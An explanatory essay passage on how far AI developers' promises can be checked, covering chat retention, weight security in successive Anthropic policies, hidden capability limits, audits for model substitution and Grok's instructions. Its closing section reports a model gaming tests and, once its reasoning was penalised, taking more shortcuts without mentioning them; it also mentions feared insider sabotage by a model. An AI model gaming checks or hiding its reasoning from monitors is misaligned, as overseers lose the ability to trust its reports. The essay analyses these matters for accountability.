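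Stein had the better legal argument. OpenAI had not broken its promise, which had always contained this exception. Lightcap was right about what users expected, though, since few people who pressed "delete" can have been thinking about a copyright case. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued in OpenAI's favour that if the company secretly trained on everything regardless of its promises, as many people believe, it would have had little reason to fight the order. His argument is suggestive, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to object, since, as he noted, customers might move to a competitor that wasn't under such an order.

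OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement with the news organisations that the court made public on October 9. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to preserve the data it had saved before that date, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Whether OpenAI kept a chat deleted before then could therefore depend on where the user lived. OpenAI also had to continue saving the outputs of certain accounts that the parties had agreed on.

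On October 22, OpenAI wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the newspaper was still demanding a set of user data from April to September. The period starts before the order, presumably because chats users deleted in April were still within OpenAI's 30-day window when the order arrived. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* reported during the dispute that OpenAI was storing these conversations securely and had not given them to anyone. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI had argued in the case that keeping logs longer, especially deleted chats, made a data breach more likely.

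A company can keep a promise to delete data only while the law allows the deletion. Shorter storage reduces the amount of data a court can order a company to preserve, which is one reason Anthropic's change from 30 days to five years matters even to users who don't mind their chats being used for training. Temporary chats are the closest thing ChatGPT offers consumers to zero retention. They stay out of the user's history and aren't used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety, and a court can order it to keep that copy longer.

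## Security of model weights: successive versions of developers' policies

Customers can decide what to type into a chatbot, but they cannot protect its weights, which the developer creates, stores and uses itself. A theft could also harm people who have never used the product, for example if the thief used the model to help make a biological weapon. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights a company's "crown jewels" because a thief could abuse them almost without restraint.

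Most of a developer's safeguards are not part of the weights. The programs that screen requests run on the developer's servers, so a thief can run the model without them. The model's training to refuse harmful requests does come with the weights, but Anthropic (2023) thought that further training could almost certainly remove it, for less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

Model weights have no equivalent of end-to-end encryption, because an AI developer has to decrypt them to run the model, and its researchers have to change them to improve it. No customer holds a key that could keep the developer's staff out. Developers' assurances about weights are therefore promises about access controls, even when software enforces those controls strictly.

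Researchers could test Dropbox and Eufy with their own devices, but outsiders can examine an AI company's weight storage only with its permission or by breaking in. Developers have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a full description of their defences would help an attacker. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so the company may not notice a theft, and if it does, the public may never hear about it.

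Weights are easier to guard than some other secrets because they are a single, very large digital object. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with research ideas, which someone can give away in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. The size of weights also makes it useful to limit how fast data can leave a company's systems, as Anthropic does, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). If a model's weights took up a terabyte and the network let out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice.

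The main public evidence is developers' safety frameworks, the policies that set out which safeguards their models require at each level of capability. Anthropic has published several versions of its framework, so readers can compare what it promised in each.

### RAND's five levels

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary of the same title that the researchers identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attackers could use each.

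| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, defines the level as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, so even SL5 is not a technical guarantee.

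In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate, because no company states its level publicly. If she is right, the leading developers could not reliably stop a serious state operation at the time.

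Anthropic uses a separate scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Its ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. Since May 2025, ASL-3 has excluded the insiders closest to the weights from the threats it covers.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to early 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised that if a model reached a specified level of capability, it would apply a matching set of safeguards or pause. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

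Under this version, ASL-3 security had to ensure that attackers without state backing were unlikely to steal model weights and that states could not do so "without significant expense". The first requirement did not cover about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's, according to a footnote.

An appendix on employees called for controls that require more than one person to approve an action, and for staff to use the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. It said that staff should know the company monitors their use of the weights, and that a dedicated team should test the defences against insiders. It exempted no group of employees. It also called for policies that "enforce security through code, limiting reliance on manual compliance". Such enforcement is about as close as a developer can come to a technical guarantee for weights, although its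 own staff write and maintain the code.

In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to specify results more than methods. The second version lists the attackers that ASL-3 security should resist: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's employees, and states that use broad techniques without singling Anthropic out. States that specifically target the company were now out of scope.

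The new list, which Anthropic described as a clarification, also removed part of the earlier promise. In 2023 the company had promised to make theft expensive for states, but the new standard required no protection against a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not make such a state much more dangerous. That is plausible for biological weapons, since a government can hire its own biologists, but less convincing if the government wants the model for spying or for its own AI industry.

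The 2024 version promised controls against "most insider risk" from employees. It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled people whom a government has recruited or coerced, as Saudi Arabia recruited people at Twitter.

The emphasis on results also made the policy less specific. For example, the 2023 version said that the prompts and outputs of ASL-3 models should be stored for at least 30 days, possibly in the customer's cloud account. The 2024 version mentioned only "any necessary retention of logs". Anthropic returned to the 30-day period in June 2026, when it limited zero data retention, and to storage in the customer's cloud that autumn.

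Anthropic moved some of the detail about security to a web page, where it called its plans "non-binding". The page is part of a log that Anthropic (2026) still maintains. According to the page, the company intended to remove permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. Employees who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. They would then receive only temporary access, with as few permissions as possible. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders.

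Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, in March 2025, did not change the security standard but dropped the company's 2023 promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic thought dangerous capabilities would not emerge in distinct levels, so it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

### The insider exemption of May 2025

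On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed the footnote about employees in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the new version, 2.2, the company promises controls against "basic insider risk" but excludes "sophisticated" and state-compromised insiders. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers, so a reader who skips the footnote would miss the exception.

The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access rather than skill. It applied to anyone who had permanent access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. A careless junior engineer with permanent access therefore counted as a sophisticated insider, and someone in the sales department probably counted as a basic one even if they were a highly skilled hacker.

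The definitions also overlap. A basic insider was someone without permanent or temporary access. An employee who could request access but had not yet done so fits both definitions, so the footnote leaves unclear whether the standard covers that person. This matters a great deal if many employees could request access.

About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. The company had not established that the model needed this standard, but applied it as a precaution because it could not rule out the need.

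In its log, Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision". It justified the change for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 security was supposed to address. The first was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Anthropic argued that this would require many people to get hold of an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to do so through a universal jailbreak (a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing the weights, it reasoned, would not change the risk much. The second was a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic's main worry there was that the model itself would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal it.

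Critics replied that people might steal a model for a different reason, such as money, and that copies could then spread to people who wanted weapons. They also argued that a stolen model could speed up research at a less careful company or in a hostile state.

This second objection is stronger than it first appears, because ASL-3 security had to be sufficient until a model reached the next threshold. For AI research, Anthropic set that threshold at the ability to double the recent rate of progress. It estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024: 4.2 times from more computing, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from improvements after training. Doubling that rate would mean two years' growth in one, or roughly 1,000-fold (35²). A model that fell just short of causing this acceleration would be extremely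 valuable to a competitor or a government, yet the policy would not have required Anthropic to protect it from the employees who worked most closely with it.

The critics also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these employees from its standard and keep out organised criminals, whom the standard still covered. Criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account or computer, so controls that cannot stop an engineer with access to the weights may not stop someone who has hijacked that engineer's laptop.

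Anthropic's actual controls may have been better than the amended policy required. Its May 2025 report on ASL-3 mentions two-party authorisation, which prevents one person from completing a sensitive action alone. This would make theft harder for an insider or a criminal using an insider's account, but it depends on the second person checking the request properly. At Zoom, for example, American staff gave Julien Jin access and data that he could not obtain by himself.

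The timing caused the most suspicion. Critics wondered whether Anthropic had discovered that it did not meet the old standard and had lowered the requirement just before it applied. There are more innocent explanations. The company may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep, or it may have found a problem in a late security assessment and contained it until the policy changed. No public evidence shows that Anthropic broke its policy. At least one critic acknowledged that other developers had made weaker commitments and that Anthropic deserved credit for publishing and explaining its changes.

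The most useful facts for settling the dispute would be how many people had access to the relevant systems in May 2025 and how many others could request it. "Minor" would be a fair description if 20 employees had access and nobody else could request it. If most of the technical staff could request access, the exemption covered a large part of the company. The policy gives neither number. Anthropic could publish both without naming anyone or explaining how its controls work.

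It would also help to know what counts as a system that "processes" weights, because running a model through a restricted interface is much less dangerous than being able to copy its files. Testing the suspicion about timing would require the dates of Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 and of any security assessments in the preceding weeks.

Judging by the wording alone, it is hard to accept that the change was "minor". The old footnote covered most insiders, and the new one left out the people best placed to steal the weights. Protecting the weights from employees who have no access to them is easier. The change added an exception to the commitment but did not withdraw it.

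### What version 3.0 replaced

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Until then, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 also provided for deleting weights that Anthropic could not secure, though the company expected to do so only rarely.

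Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Most of the demanding requirements for weight security are now recommendations. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. It also recommends that developers be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use that access to cause a catastrophe. This standard would cover the employees whom version 2.2 exempted, but Anthropic has not promised to meet it.

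Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more capable models, it promises to fund ambitious security research and to keep central logs of all critical development work. AI systems will search these logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including Anthropic's own AI models. If this monitoring works, it could catch a thief with authorised access, but it would detect theft more than prevent it.

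Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited RAND's own statement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

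Anthropic also argued that a careful developer that stopped while others continued might leave the world less safe, since the least careful companies would then set the pace of development. This is a better argument against pausing than against securing the weights, because Anthropic can secure its model whether or not competitors secure theirs. Competition still affects the decision, because strong security slows research. Engineers may have to work without the internet, or wait for a colleague to inspect their code each time they handle the weights. Anthropic's security also achieves less if a thief can take an equally capable model from a less secure company.

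After the May 2025 amendment, one critic predicted that Anthropic might loosen the policy substantially and cite other developers' weaker precautions as the reason. Others expected developers to rewrite any safety policy that got in the way of a release. Version 3.0 gives these critics some support, but it was not a complete reversal, because earlier versions already contained exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to relax its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless race by a rogue state, and version 2.2 let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 made competitors' behaviour central to the policy instead of leaving it to an emergency clause.

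In the rewrite, Anthropic openly withdrew the unconditional promise. Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument about their own models, Anthropic will delay until its protection is at least as good as theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

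### Roadmaps, reports and reviewers

In return for the weaker commitments, Anthropic promised to publish more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other areas, which the company says are not "hard commitments". The company will grade its own progress and says it will try not to lower goals merely because it has failed to reach them. In April 2026, it reported launching the security research projects it had planned.

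Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its models' dangers, the safeguards in place and how well they work. It must track and disclose any important departure from the practices described in a report. This could make a change like the one in May 2025 easier to judge, if the reports describe insider controls in enough detail.

An outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot assess the risk themselves. The reviewer sees a nearly complete copy and publishes an assessment, including an opinion on whether the removals were justified. In February 2026, Anthropic's models did not yet require such a review, though the company was running trials. The critic who had correctly expected looser promises had also correctly expected stronger commitments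 to transparency.

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. In April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, it narrowed its description of the second weapons threshold, for which it recommends SL4 to the industry.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires the company to share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have ordinary clearance as before. Those staff now receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. Restricting access reduces the damage that one disloyal employee can do, but it also reduces the number of honest employees who can notice that a published claim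 is wrong.

The table summarises how the treatment of attackers has changed.

| Version | Outside attackers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Non-state attackers, except about ten very well-resourced groups; theft must be costly for states | Controls requiring several people; no stated exemption |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks | Most insiders, but not highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state |
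| 2.2, May 2025 | Unchanged | Only insiders without access to systems that process weights |
| 3.0, February 2026 | ASL-3 protections or better; SL4 recommended to the industry for more dangerous models | Plan to log and analyse their activity; protection against all insiders recommended to the industry |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same approach as 3.0 | Same approach as 3.0 |

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

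OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks soon after Anthropic's first version. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, models with "High" capability in a dangerous area require security controls that meet a matching "High" standard. OpenAI lists types of control, including access management and audits, but does not tie the standard to one of RAND's levels. For "Critical" capability, it promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic reorganised its policy around a competitor clause ten months later.

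Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly in 2025, which makes the policy easier to compare with outside standards. It recommended security of about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. But SL2 is not meant to stop a determined insider, so the recommendation for weapons had much the same gap that Anthropic's critics complained about. Google DeepMind also presented the levels as recommendations whose value depends partly on whether other developers adopt them.

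Of the three developers, Anthropic has been the most explicit about which employees its standard excludes, and this made it easier to criticise. A developer that promises only "access management" can exempt the same people without publishing an amendment.

### Unauthorised use is not theft of weights

In 2026, unauthorised people gained access to an Anthropic model whose use the company had restricted. That was a failure of access control, but it differs from theft of the model's weights because an unauthorised user sends prompts to a model that still runs on computers controlled by the developer or its partner. The developer can screen the requests, study the logs and close the account. Once a thief has copied the weights, the developer can do none of this and cannot get the copy back.

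Unauthorised use can still cause serious harm, especially if the developer restricted the model because of what it can do. It is also some evidence of how well a company controls who uses its products, but much weaker evidence of how securely it stores the weights, which may have entirely separate protection.

### What the policies leave unknown

None of these documents can show whether a control exists or works. Anthropic might have tightened its controls in May 2025 while relaxing the written standard, or done the reverse. A safety framework can also become outdated, as Uber's promise of continuous monitoring did.

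Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for plans to have independent experts validate the company's threat assessment, test a sample of its controls and try to break in. But the outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year covers whether it followed the policy's procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a security report without finding out whether an engineer could steal the weights.

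The new external reviews of Risk Reports go further because the reviewer can challenge Anthropic's reasoning. The reviewer still starts from the company's description of its security, however, and the policy does not require a separate attempt to defeat the controls. Outside groups also score developers on weight security, and some laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but both depend heavily on what the companies disclose.

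A long period without a reported theft would not resolve the question either. It could mean that the controls are good, that nobody capable has tried, or that someone has succeeded and kept quiet.

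## Model behaviour: developers' disclosures and tests from outside

Outsiders need a company's permission to examine how it stores its weights, but anyone with an account can question its models and study the answers. AI developers tell customers which model answers their requests, what instructions and filters it runs with, and how they trained it. Customers can partly test the claims about the model's identity and instructions, but they can hardly test those about training, because it took place earlier, on the developer's own machines.

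A developer can put a different model behind the same product name, or rewrite the model's instructions within minutes, so its claims about model behaviour are not normally technical guarantees. Customers rely on the developer's internal rules about such changes and on its willingness to disclose them.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests for help with developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. It said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

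According to the passage, Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5 itself, which would "not fall back to a different model". The company could do this by rewriting the user's prompt, adding a small set of extra trained weights, or using steering vectors, which alter the numbers inside a model as it runs to push it towards or away from some behaviour. The customer would get a worse answer than Fable 5 could have given. Some readers thought instead that Anthropic would secretly switch them to a weaker model, and *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the plan that way.

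Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent average amounts of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. The true share was probably lower, since companies that build AI systems are likely to be heavy users.

Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own, and wanted a restriction that would work on people who ignore terms of service. It also had a practical reason to keep the restriction secret, because a user who sees a refusal knows to rephrase the request. For cybersecurity and biology, however, Anthropic accepted that risk and told users when it had passed their request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

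According to Fortune (2026), the backlash began within hours. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use it, so the frontier would not advance. Anthropic was doing the opposite, which in his view advanced the frontier and increased the company's own power.

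Howard's argument has some force against Anthropic's stated motive, but a company can reasonably decline to help its competitors. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts the restriction as legitimate but calls its invisibility a serious mistake. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another tool, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may conclude that a good idea doesn't work, or spend a week looking for a bug in their own code. Someone whom Anthropic's software had flagged by mistake would also not have known to complain. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put wide coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner, which made such mistakes likely.

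On June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune. In its apps, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. Programmers using the API would get a refusal that stated the reason, unless they had chosen to have another model answer. Anthropic kept the restriction, which the spokesperson also justified by saying that foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their chips.

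Anthropic also rewrote the relevant parts of its *System Card* (2026) and recorded the edits in a changelog, which Dropbox had not done with its help page in 2011. The revised card no longer contains the original passage, but it describes the first version of the safeguards as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and discloses that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

The spokesperson promised, "You will see this every time it happens." Anthropic's software implements that promise, but customers cannot confirm that it does so every time. They learned about the hidden limits because Anthropic disclosed them, not because anyone had detected them.

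Even the visible version made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not test the model fully because it refused some prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5, which has the same weights, scored 84.3% because Opus 4.8 took over partway through 20.9% of the attempts. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself. A customer comparing Fable 5 with a competitor needs the 84.3% figure, but someone assessing the danger of the underlying model needs the 88.0% figure.

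### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Customers who suspect a substitution can test for it statistically. The best-developed methods began with open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host for a fee per request. A host can save money by quantising the weights, or storing them with less numerical precision, which slightly changes the answers. It can also add a watermark or run a cheaper model.

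In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed sending the same prompts repeatedly to the host and to a reference copy of the model. A model's output is partly random, so two identical copies can give different answers. The auditor therefore tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

To do this, the researchers counted the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). They averaged these counts to calculate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

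MMD = (average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the host's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two collections)

If both collections come from the same model, answers should match about as often between the collections as within them, so the result should be near zero.

Suppose the reference copy answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the host answers "the dog sat" and "a dog sat". The two answers from each source have two matching words. The four possible comparisons between the sources have 2, 1, 1 and 0 matches, an average of 1, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. To judge whether that is unusually large, the auditor shuffles the answers into new groups and recalculates. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two splits each give −1. The real grouping has the largest value, but that would happen by chance one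 time in three, so the auditor needs many more answers before accusing the host.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a short passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected quantised and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. It detected a swap to another model every time, except between some members of Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

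They then tested 31 services through which nine companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every model from Perplexity, an AI search company, failed. Its version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an unrelated OpenAI model, did.

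A host can fail the test without cheating, because a software bug or an undisclosed setting can also affect its answers. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed a technique that would change the answers. One was Together AI, whose services all passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest that the paper declares. The researchers did not share their results with any of the hosts before publication.

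### Hosts that try to avoid detection

The 2024 MMD test works best on a host that treats every request alike. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considered a host that tries to avoid detection, perhaps by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. When 20% of a large model's answers came from a quantised version, the test flagged the host about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. With smaller models, it usually failed even when the host had replaced every answer, a much less encouraging result than Gao and colleagues had reported.

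Other methods did no better at detecting quantisation. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but they scored between 48% and 52% when comparing a model with its quantised version, which is no better than guessing. Quantisation also barely changed scores on standard exams. One large Llama model scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test, and its quantised version scored 77.84%.

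Asking a model to identify itself was even less useful. Models could often name their developer, but when asked about their size or numerical precision, they gave reliable answers less than 5% of the time. A host could also tell the model to claim a different identity. One line of instructions made three other models much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

A host can also recognise an audit by keeping a list of well-known test questions, then send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. Auditors can make this harder by writing their own questions and spreading them over ordinary accounts, but repeated prompts may still look suspicious.

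Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token and are sensitive to small changes in the weights. However, they also vary somewhat between computers, and the auditor needs a reference copy to compare them with. The host can also withhold them. In March 2025, OpenAI supplied them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic supplied none. The researchers thought that hardware that can prove which model is running would be more robust, if providers agreed to use it.

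Methods have improved since then. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, a test that adjusts the number of questions according to how informative each one is. When one model has completely replaced another, IRIS can use a single question to rank a substituted service as more suspicious than an honest one about 99% of the time. If the host diverts only some requests, IRIS estimates the fraction diverted and identifies the likely substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates this fraction, using 16 models from ten families, including Claude and GPT.

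Both tools are for checking intermediaries that pass requests on to other companies' models. Even for a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, their customers can buy answers directly from the developer to use as a reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the 2024 test to compare three unofficial resellers with the official services. One reseller's answers, sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, differed detectably from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a reseller as honest, since the result covers only the answers the researchers collected.

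### How many questions an auditor needs

Rare diversions are hard to find even with a perfect test, because the auditor has to encounter one first. If a provider diverts a fraction d of requests at random, the probability that an auditor's n requests include at least one diverted request is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Share of requests diverted | Chance that 100 questions include one | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
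|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% | 3% | 9,985 |

The auditor must then recognise the diverted answers. If the test detects only half of them, the 63% in the first row falls to 39%. The test may also flag undiverted answers by mistake. If 1% of requests are diverted and the test wrongly flags 1% of undiverted answers, 100 questions will produce about one diverted answer and one false alarm. The auditor then has to look for more alarms than chance would produce, which takes a larger sample.

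The last row, which uses Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5, shows that an outsider who asked random questions would almost certainly have missed the hidden limits. But those limits depended on the subject. Auditors who learned this from Anthropic's disclosure could have triggered them far more often by asking only about training infrastructure and chip design.

### Why closed models are harder to check

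Even a well-targeted test of Fable 5 would have had no reference copy to compare it with, because the natural choice, Mythos 5, was available only to approved partners. Customers can check a reseller's version of a model against Anthropic's, but they have nothing similar to check Anthropic's version against.

They could save a model's answers on release day and compare them with later ones, a use Gao and colleagues suggested for their method. This can show that something has changed, but not whether the change was legitimate. Developers regularly fix bugs, adjust filters and release new versions, so the saved answers soon come from a version that customers no longer use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, less than three months after Fable 5 came out, and version 5.2 followed in November.

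Some recent research tries to avoid the need for a reference copy. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit how much reasoning effort a service uses to produce its answers, which matters to customers who pay for reasoning they cannot see.

A developer usually knows more about an outside tester than about a reseller's customers. Professional evaluators often use accounts in their own names and publish their questions, so a dishonest developer could recognise them and give them better service than everyone else. Nobody has shown that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google does this, but a good score from a known evaluator can't rule it out.

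### Grok's instructions

A developer can greatly change a model's behaviour without replacing or retraining it. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, which is instructions that the company adds before the user's message. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had repeated trouble with the system prompt for its chatbot, Grok.

In February, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking anyone. On May 14, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X, including to people who had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions and acknowledged that someone had got around its review process.

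xAI promised a 24-hour monitoring team and extra checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". This was an access-control promise despite the word "can't", because xAI decides who reviews a change and what they may approve. The company also began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, where anyone could read them and see later edits.

Publishing the instructions was the more useful step because it gave outsiders something to check. They could compare the public file with what Grok revealed about its instructions, or run the same model with those instructions and see whether it behaved similarly. Neither method is conclusive, because a model can misquote its instructions, and the live service may not use the public file or may have other software that adds text. Filters are even harder to inspect because they can run as separate programs whose rules the model never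 receives.

The new controls did not prevent a worse episode less than two months later, on July 8, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The public file included a recent instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them. But when xAI apologised on July 12, it blamed an update to separate code that had been active for about 16 hours. That update gave the bot on X instructions not to fear offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering.

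xAI did not blame this failure on an unauthorised employee. Its promise in May had addressed edits that avoided review, but a reviewer can also approve a bad edit or fail to foresee its effects. The July episode doesn't show that xAI broke the promise, only that the promise covered a smaller part of the problem than the public might have assumed.

The same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk had said. The text that users extracted contained no instruction to do this. The behaviour seems to have come from how the model interpreted its own identity, which training had shaped, so no one could have predicted it by reading the instructions.

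xAI changed the instructions again in response. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published that August, the company reported evaluations for both its web app and the version it sells to businesses through an API. This is sensible, since a test of one product may say little about another that uses the same model with different instructions.

### Google's accidental training penalty

The third claim, about training, depends almost entirely on what the developer discloses. On October 13, 2026, Google published a report on the safety of its model Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post about the report, describes a mistake in one training run that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

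Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have software read it, to check whether the model is taking shortcuts. For example, a model asked to fix a program might instead change the tests so that the broken program passes. If it writes "I could just change the test" in its reasoning, the developer has a chance to catch it.

During training, software scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Google penalised shortcuts, and accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Both improve the score, so this kind of training can't distinguish between them.

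When the model was penalised for what it wrote in its reasoning, the shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61%. Anyone who looked only at its reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the penalty had made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

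That policy is an internal promise about training, and the episode shows that a software error can break such a promise without any employee ignoring a rule, as in Dropbox's 2011 login failure. Google deserves credit for publishing figures that made its training look less reliable, which also makes the figures more credible. However, they describe one run and do not show how often such errors happen at Google or anywhere else. A developer that reports no errors may have made none, failed to notice them or decided not to publish them.

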